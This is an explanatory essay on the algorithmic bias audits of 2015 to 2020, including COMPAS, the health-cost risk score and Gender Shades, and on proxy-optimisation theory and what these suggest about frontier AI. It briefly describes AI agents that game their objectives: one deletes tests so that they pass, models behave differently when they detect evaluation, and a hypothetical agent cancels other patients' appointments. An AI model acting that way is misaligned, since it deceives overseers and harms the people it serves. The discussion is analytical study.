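# What the algorithmic bias audits of 2015 to 2020 revealed and missed about risks from advanced AI

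## The bias audits of 2015 to 2020 and the systems they studied

A bias audit tests whether a computer system's errors or decisions differ between groups of people, such as Black and white defendants or women and men. Between 2015 and 2020, journalists and academic researchers audited software for face analysis, criminal justice and health care. Several of their findings became standard examples in the debate about the harms of artificial intelligence.

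*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Balakrishnan, 2022), a summary of a paper by Briana Vecchione, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, traces the practice to activist social science research of the 1940s and 1950s, which aimed to expose discrimination before statutes prohibited it. Later researchers answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, identical except for a name that suggested a Black or a white applicant, and counted the callbacks. Software audits vary more in method. Some auditors reverse-engineer a program, some compare its accuracy across groups, and some search for inputs on which it fails outright.

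### The main cases

- July 2015: Google's new Photos app, which tagged users' pictures automatically, labelled two Black people "gorillas". One of them, the software developer Jacky Alcine, complained on Twitter, and the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* carried the company's apology; Google also removed the label, along with those for chimps and monkeys, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*.
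- 2016: The American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to courts and prison services to estimate a person's risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people, a finding that Northpointe disputed.
- July 2016: Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings lie close together. The title gives the analogy that came out of an embedding built from Google News articles.
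- October 2016: Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, took an algorithm from PredPol, a vendor of software that forecasts where crime will happen, and ran it on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Its forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal.
- 2018: Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women against at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.
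- October 2019: *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), an article in the journal *Science*, examined a program that health systems used to pick out patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the program predicted the cost of care and not illness.

### What the systems had in common

Most of these systems were classifiers, which assign an input to a category or give it a score and take no further action. The gender programs are the clearest example, since they only labeled a photograph "male" or "female". COMPAS had a more elaborate input of 137 questions, which the defendant answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The questions included whether a parent had ever been to jail and whether the defendant agreed that a hungry person has a right to steal. None were about race. The output was only a rating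 of low, medium or high risk, based on a score of up to ten. PredPol's algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes to compute a crime rate for each square of a city grid, and flagged the squares with the highest rates for the next day's patrols.

Each system did one narrow job, so an auditor could define a mistake in advance. The model was also fixed, or nearly so. A vendor set the formula and its customers ran it as delivered, so one month's results were a fair guide to the next month's. PredPol was a partial exception. Its procedure stayed the same, but it calculated each day's forecast from the latest police records, which depended partly on where the police had been.

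The last common feature is that somebody else acted on the output. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. In 2013 the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail and the defence agreed to a plea deal. After seeing COMPAS scores that put Zilly at high risk of future violent crime, Judge James Babler rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Northpointe's founder, Tim Brennan, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler cut the term to 18 months and said that this was probably what he would have given without the score. By his account, the score had probably added six months to the original sentence, which it could do only because a state put it in the court file and a judge relied on it.

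That human step can make outcomes better or worse, and an audit of the score alone does not measure its effect. A biased judge may disregard a fair bail recommendation, as Balakrishnan points out, in which case the software's fairness does not help the defendant.

Two of the cases fit the pattern badly. One is the word embedding, which has no task of its own and which engineers build into other software, such as search engines. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that existing definitions of fairness assumed a set of individuals to classify, which an embedding does not have. They had to reason about consequences by example. If two graduate students had web pages that differed only in the names John and Mary, a search engine that used the embedding might rank John's higher for a query about computer science. Of all the cases, this one is closest to a modern language model, which is also a general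 component with many uses and no single error rate.

The policing study is the other awkward fit. Lum and Isaac fed Oakland's data into an algorithm that PredPol had published. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, observed that they had not worked with actual predictions. Their study therefore examines a real product's method and what it would have done in a city, but not how any police department used it.

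### Frontier systems and agents

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools that its developers or users give it. People increasingly use these systems as agents, which pursue a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials, says these actions can include creating files, doing things on the web and delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Its companion report on risk management identifies agents as a rapidly growing source of risk.

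Suppose a hospital replaced its risk score with an agent that could read records, send messages and book appointments, and staff told it to get the sickest patients into the extra-care programme. The old score gave each patient one number, which a researcher could compare with the patient's health. The agent would produce a series of searches, judgements and messages, each dependent on the one before. It might enrol the right patients but cancel other people's appointments to make room for them. Comparing enrolment rates by race would still be worthwhile, but it would not detect those cancellations.

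A second difference is how the systems respond to testing. A scoring formula gives the same answers the same score, whoever submits them. Some recent models show evaluation awareness, meaning that they can detect when they are being tested, and this may change their behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives this as a reason to trust some assessments less. It covers only general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, a rule that would also exclude COMPAS and PredPol. The bias audits and current safety research therefore study almost separate sets of systems, and anyone who wants to apply a lesson from one to the other has to show that it transfers.

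### Proxy objectives and misalignment

The health-care case is the usual example of a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers train a system on in place of what they want. The health systems wanted to find patients with complex needs. Spending records were available, and spending looked like a good stand-in for illness by some measures of accuracy. But because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients, so predicted spending understated how ill they were.

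Predictive policing has the same gap between what the software is meant to predict and what the data contain. Police databases hold the crimes that police recorded, and officers record more crime where they patrol more. *To predict and serve?* describes the software as "predicting future policing, not future crime." Kristian Lum made the same point in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a short account for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). She explained that the patterns an algorithm learns from such data are patterns in how police record crime.

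Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a programming agent told to fix a piece of software until it passes its tests might delete the tests. A proxy objective is part of how people set up the training, and a poor one is only one possible cause of misalignment. Whether the health-care program was itself a small case of misalignment depends on how strictly one reads "pursuit". It predicted costs, as its makers built it to do, but it could not act to bring about any outcome and would not have resisted a better choice of target.

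### Audits and access

Outside the study of bias, "audit" has a wider meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet stated requirements. Such an audit might check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, without comparing groups of people.

How much an auditor can find out depends on how much access the developer gives. Black-box access is limited to a model's inputs and outputs. Buolamwini and Gebru had this kind of access when they ran photographs through the three gender classifiers and compared the outputs with the correct labels. White-box access covers a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its internal activations, which are the values it computes while producing an answer. An auditor with the weights can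 train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability emerges that ordinary questions had not revealed. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, in part because it lets them try new inputs. ProPublica's audit, the most famous of the bias audits, did not meet that standard. ProPublica worked from scores already given to people who had been arrested, and Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret. Bolukbasi and colleagues had much more access because their main embedding was public, so they could download it and examine all 300 numbers behind each word. Both teams found evidence of bias. An auditor with little access can still detect unequal error rates, because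 they show up in a table of past decisions if the table is long enough.

### Three questions for each lesson

"Does the lesson carry over?" is too coarse a question to put to these cases. A finding about a classifier can be a good guide to a frontier system in one respect and no guide in another. It helps to ask three things separately:

1. Is the mechanism the same? That is, does the failure come about in the same way in both kinds of system?
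2. Would the same test detect it?
3. Would the same remedy work?

The health-care program predicted cost as a stand-in for illness, and developers also train frontier models on measurable stand-ins, such as the ratings people give to a model's answers. It is more doubtful that the same test for bias would work on these models. Researchers could expose the program's bias because they had a second measure, signs of uncontrolled illness, that was closer than spending to what the health systems wanted. For an agent's work there is often no second measure on file, and the agent may behave differently during the check. The obvious remedy for the health-care program is to predict illness instead of cost, but it is hard to see an equivalent where nobody has recorded what the user really meant.

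A remedy can also carry over to advanced AI when the mechanism behind the original failure does not. Outside auditors, for example, may be worth having for a failure that no bias audit found.

### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on these questions, some stronger than others. Records of past decisions can show how a system in real use treated real people, but not how the same people would have fared under a different formula. Researchers can use such records only if somebody releases them. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica said that it chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws.

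Researchers use simulations to answer such "what if" questions. A simulation can show that a mechanism could produce an effect, given the numbers the researchers put in. Lum and Isaac, for example, assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the forecasts sent them. A field trial runs the system in some places or for some people and not for others, so it can show what difference the system made in practice. A theorem applies most widely because it holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but someone still has to show that a given product meets them.

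In a controlled test, the researcher chooses the inputs and can establish how performance varies with the factor under study. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, used a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. A case report, like Alcine's complaint about his photographs, shows that a failure can happen but not how often. Studies of documents and citations provide evidence about people, such as what a company promised or which earlier work researchers cited. A missing citation is weak evidence that the researchers did not know the work.

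## Audits from records: COMPAS, health costs and the wrong target

The audits of COMPAS and of the health-care program both used existing records. The researchers compared each person's score with what that person's file showed a year or two later. ProPublica worked from outside the company that made COMPAS, using public records. The health-care researchers had the program's inputs, its outputs and the outcome it had been trained to predict, so they could explain the bias as well as measure it.

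### How ProPublica matched scores to arrests

ProPublica filed a public records request with the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, and received the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward used the score mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial, so the reporters discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records caused some wrong matches. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75%.

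ProPublica also had to decide what counted as reoffending. Northpointe's guide said the score predicted a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so ProPublica looked for a new arrest in that period. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The clerk's records covered only Broward, so a charge in another county would not have counted.

To compare errors, the reporters looked at 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of rearrest. Their results for the two largest groups were as follows.

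| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

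ProPublica's charge of bias rested on the two error rates. COMPAS erred towards harshness for Black defendants and towards leniency for white defendants.

The gap between Black and white defendants remains under a stricter definition of high risk. Some critics thought a medium score was too low a bar, but when ProPublica counted only "high" scores, Black defendants were about three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high rating.

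### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had compared the wrong rates. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing who reoffended, but a judge reading a score knows only the rating. On this view, a high rating should indicate the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The last row of the table suggests that it roughly did, since 63% of Black defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants.

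Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity and confirms that COMPAS had it, at least for cutoffs of four and above on the ten-point scale. She also describes a separate reply to ProPublica by Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp. They found that COMPAS was also calibrated, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

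So the two sides hardly disagreed about the data. Northpointe's best evidence was in ProPublica's own tables.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic ties these rates together. Her formula has four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
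- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score does flag.

Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so wrong flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing by the share of the group that does not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

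FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score flags 325 of them. With a PPV of 0.6, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 400 people reoffend. The score flags 260 of them and about 173 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or 29%.

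A person who will not reoffend is therefore 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group than in the second, although the score performs equally well in both by the other two measures. This gap comes from the difference in base rates and can arise without race as an input.

In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive value could not also have equal error rates. This does not make the gap ProPublica found inevitable. The false positive rates, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, were further apart than in the example, partly because COMPAS also missed a far smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior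 offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups. If a set of people in either group have a score of 0.3, then 30% of them reoffend.
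- Balance for the negative class. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Then *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* is 1, then *y* has to be 0 and the prediction is perfect. If *x* is less than 1, only one value of *p* solves the equation, so the groups must have equal base rates.

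The theorem applies to any way of producing the scores, including a judge's unaided estimate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a predictor can come close to meeting all three fairness conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. When base rates differ, a more capable predictor therefore still faces the conflict unless it is close to perfect. COMPAS was far from perfect. By ProPublica's calculation, it correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

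### Which rate to equalise

A court cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose among them. Chouldechova calculated that if the predictive value for Black defendants stayed at the white level, 59%, lowering their false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the predictive values differ, which an agency could do by setting a separate cutoff for each group. The drawback, which Northpointe had in mind, is that a "high risk" label would then mean something different for a Black defendant than for a white one.

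Her case for taking error rates seriously depends on what happens to people who get a high score. Suppose a rule gave everyone with a high rating the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the groups' average sentences would differ by the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a one-year gap, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not have. If a high rating brought extra support instead of extra prison time, the same error rates would be much less troubling. An auditor choosing a measure therefore has to consider how the scores are used.

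### Rearrest is itself a proxy

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated people with a new arrest as having reoffended and people without one as having stayed out of crime. Chouldechova pointed out that people without a new arrest may still have reoffended, because police never identify many offenders. According to the FBI figures she cites, police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the "false positives" in the Broward data may therefore be people who reoffended without being caught. If police catch members of one group more often than the other, both sides' calculations could be misleading.

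The racial bias in arrest data seems to differ by type of crime. For drug crime, there is evidence that arrests overstate Black offending because police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle in which concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same. For assault and robbery, however, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Chouldechova and four colleagues, 2021) found that white offenders were generally more likely to be arrested. One explanation that fits the data is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black. The estimated effect of race changed with the sample of crimes, so this result needs caution. Arrest rates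 also varied widely by place and type of offence, so an auditor could not correct the Broward figures with a single adjustment for race.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes the investigation as having helped propel research on algorithmic fairness, and researchers adopted the Broward records as a standard test for new methods. *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, a datasheet on those records, mentions criticism that this practice lacks context from criminal justice. A method that does well on the benchmark has equalised some statistic about rearrests between groups, but we don't know whether it has done the same for crime.

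### The health-care program

Nobody in the COMPAS dispute had a better measure of reoffending than arrests, but health care researchers did have a better measure of illness than cost. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

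The software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Unlike defendants, patients could benefit from a high score, because the hospital used the scores to find candidates for an extra-care programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

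Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both this study and the impossibility theorem, which the study cites as a reason to choose one test instead of attempting them all. The researchers chose a form of calibration because the hospital used the score to rank people by need. They applied it first with cost as the outcome and then with health.

The program predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who looked only at these numbers would have had little reason to suspect bias against Black patients.

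The algorithm did badly on health. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more anaemia.

Both results can hold because Black patients had lower medical costs than equally sick White patients, by $1,801 a year for a given number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for planned care, such as inpatient surgery and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including mistrust of the health system, the way doctors treat Black patients, and problems with transport, work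 and child care that make appointments harder to keep. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, a program that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how sick Black patients were.

To measure the problem, the researchers simulated a fairer cutoff. They replaced healthier White patients just above the line with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure measures the gap and does not forecast what a better program would achieve, because the swaps used illnesses that showed up in the year after the score's inputs, and no hospital could have known about those illnesses in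 advance.

### What happened when the researchers changed the label

Label choice means choosing which recorded outcome a predictor should learn to predict. The researchers called it "perhaps the single most important decision" in building such a program, and they tested that claim. They trained three new predictors on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The researchers then looked at the patients in the remaining third whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

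| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The 14.1% figure comes from the researchers' own cost predictor. The program in use, which its maker had trained on national data, produced the 17.7% in the earlier simulation. In this experiment, changing the label almost doubled the number of Black patients in the top group, while the kind of model and the patients stayed the same.

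The new label was worse at finding expensive patients. The group chosen for chronic illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the group chosen for cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for a programme partly intended to save money, and it was also the usual choice in the industry. That makes the case more worrying, because a developer who followed normal practice would have made the same mistake. Wiens, Price and Sjoding (2020), in *Diagnosing bias in data-driven algorithms for healthcare*, drew the same lesson, that developers need to think carefully about their labels.

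Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrollment rate the same, 18.3% would have been Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. People are often reassured when a human makes the final decision based on an automated score, but at this hospital that made less difference than the label did.

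After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. When the article appeared, they were still working together on a better version that the company might release later, and the researchers were unpaid. The 84% reduction was measured on stored data, and there was no evidence yet about the effect on patients' care.

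### Why inside data mattered

The researchers could detect the bias without the program's internal workings, using its scores, the patients' race and a measure of health that it had not been trained on. Testing the scores only against cost, the label chosen for training, would not have revealed the bias, because the program predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

The health-cost researchers could explain the bias only because they knew that the label, the "risk" in the risk score, was spending. They could then compare spending with illness, find the $1,801 gap and try other labels. ProPublica could not do anything similar with COMPAS. It reported that Northpointe gave it only the basics of the formula, shortly before publication, and that these included education and whether the defendant had a job. The reporters could show who received the wrong score, but they could not retrain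 the score on a different outcome and see what changed.

Frontier models can have the same problem. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and then tests it on new ratings from similar people, a good result shows only that the model earns good ratings. If raters tend to approve of confident wrong answers, the test shares that flaw with the training and will miss it, much as a check against cost did for the health-care program. That program had no way to exploit the flaw in its measure, unlike systems that search for high scores. In both settings, the basic precaution is to keep some measure of the real goal out of training.

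### Later work on label bias

Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic data with similar statistical properties. Two papers from 2024 used the synthetic data to study what happens when developers try to improve a program without changing the label it predicts.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained a model on cost without race as an input. At the same score, White patients cost more than Black patients, a gap that a developer might reasonably want to correct. Adding race as an input brought the costs into line at the 55th percentile, which a developer who tracked only cost would have recorded as progress on fairness. But it also widened the gap in chronic illness, because the model could now learn that equally sick Black patients cost less and lower their scores.

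Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined the common belief that a predictor should use all available data. They give the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes than the other, since the police there catch a larger share of crimes. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, that person is also less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

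If an extra input has a linear effect in the model, developers should drop it when its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs, holding the other inputs fixed. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more data helps, as people usually believe.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic health data to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only 128. The smaller model left out past spending and demographic details such as race. At every programme size tested, it identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. In this case, a developer who had to use cost as the label, even though it was the wrong one, could have improved both accuracy and fairness by removing those inputs.

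Their other test was less conclusive, and probably more typical. It used 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county. The data included rearrests but not actual offending, so they had to simulate the offending, and which model did better depended on their assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, but worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Mhasawade and colleagues met the same obstacle, since their method needs at least one unbiased measure to expose a biased one, and they leave open what to do without it.

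Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of cases. A sample far too small to train a model on may still be large enough to check one. For an AI agent, experts might review a few hundred finished tasks in detail, although this works only where they can recognise a good result.

### One algorithm at one hospital

The health-care study examined a single program at a single hospital and compared only two racial groups. The manufacturer's replication makes a local accident unlikely, but the company ran that check itself on its own customers' data. The study calls the program typical of the industry, citing a Society of Actuaries review that evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. It also cites an industry estimate that tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. That estimate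 counts everyone the tools score, and nobody has shown that all of the tools have a gap of similar size.

The measure of health is imperfect too, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and patients' access to care as well as disease. If Black patients were more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the true gap would be larger than 26.3%. The laboratory results partly protect against this problem, but only for patients who had the tests.

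Illness is also an imperfect target, because the hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It assumed that these were the sickest, and the study relies on that assumption without testing it. Some very sick patients may be beyond the help of a nurse and a few more appointments, while the same care might prevent a crisis for someone less ill. A program trained to predict illness would still select the sickest patients.

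## Theorems and experiments on systems that optimise a proxy

The health-care program misjudged need only as far as cost and need already differed in the hospital's records. As a predictor, it did not widen that gap, but an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest, can widen the gap between a proxy and the real goal. If the hospital had rewarded an agent for lowering patients' costs, the agent could have arranged better treatment, but it could also have made appointments harder to book, which would have saved money and left people sicker. Spending would then have been an even worse guide to health.

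### A reward that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem mathematically. A person cares about *L* features of the world, called attributes, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person has to act through a robot, whose reward depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its reward as far as resources allow.

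In a simple example, two goods in amounts *a* and *b*, with *a* + *b* = 10, are worth ln *a* + ln *b* to a person, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The reward counts only *a*.

| *a* (the reward) | *b* | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

A robot that starts at (2, 8) does some good at first. Anyone who checked its work at (5, 5) would find that reward and value had risen together. After that, the reward keeps rising while the value falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

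In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

A floor might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives a condition, called compactness, under which the outcome is certain to be bad. Compactness means that, for any level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Compactness holds if and only if, for every *u*, however low, every continuous and increasing reward that omits something, and every attribute it omits, optimisation eventually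 brings value down to *u* or below when that attribute's floor is low enough. The two-good example satisfies compactness if one measures each good by its logarithm, which is a large negative number for amounts near zero.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises, levels off and then drops. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, so in this model choosing better metrics only delays the loss.

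### How far the theorem reaches

The condition about floors matters a great deal. If *b* cannot fall below 2 in the example, the robot stops at (8, 2), with a value of 2.77. A person who began at (1, 9), with a value of 2.20, is better off for having used the robot. Neth makes this criticism in *Against Proxy Optimization* and adds that compactness excludes any scale of value with a worst possible outcome, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm on such a scale.

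He proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which holds if some attribute missing from the reward is above its floor today and any feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition seems reasonable for hospitals, where no saving would make up for completely neglecting some kinds of care. Neither argument gives a rate, so this could take a long time.

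Cost is also a different kind of proxy from the ones in the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reward includes some of the things people value and omits others, whereas a health system uses spending because it correlates with illness. Neth shows that the first theorem still covers such a proxy, because the theorem requires only that the reward increase with whatever it measures. If health competes with the rewarded quantity for resources, the robot will reduce health to its minimum, and the correlation that justified the proxy will disappear in the process.

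In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes provably ends in catastrophe once a system is capable enough, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. They acknowledge that most known cases of objectives going wrong have been benign, and that developers could usually fix the objective. The case for catastrophe therefore rests on the proof and its assumptions rather than on past cases.

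Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could leave the unrewarded attributes as they are, or the person could keep revising the reward. In the example, the person would always reward whichever good was scarcer. Revision works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. Neth objects that the person would also have to measure the attributes that were left out because they are hard to measure. The health-cost researchers could switch labels only because the hospital had recorded illness as well as spending.

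### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers could test these ideas on language models. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, as a proxy for human judgement. They then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises too hard against this proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

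Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected.

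Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it. For best-of-*n*, the gold score *R* followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at *d* = α/β. The researchers settled on this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with β log *d* in place of β*d*.

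Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall, much as random noise in a label would not have produced the racial gap in the health-care scores. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the chosen answers would be worse than their scores suggested, but selecting more strongly for a high proxy score would still improve them on average.

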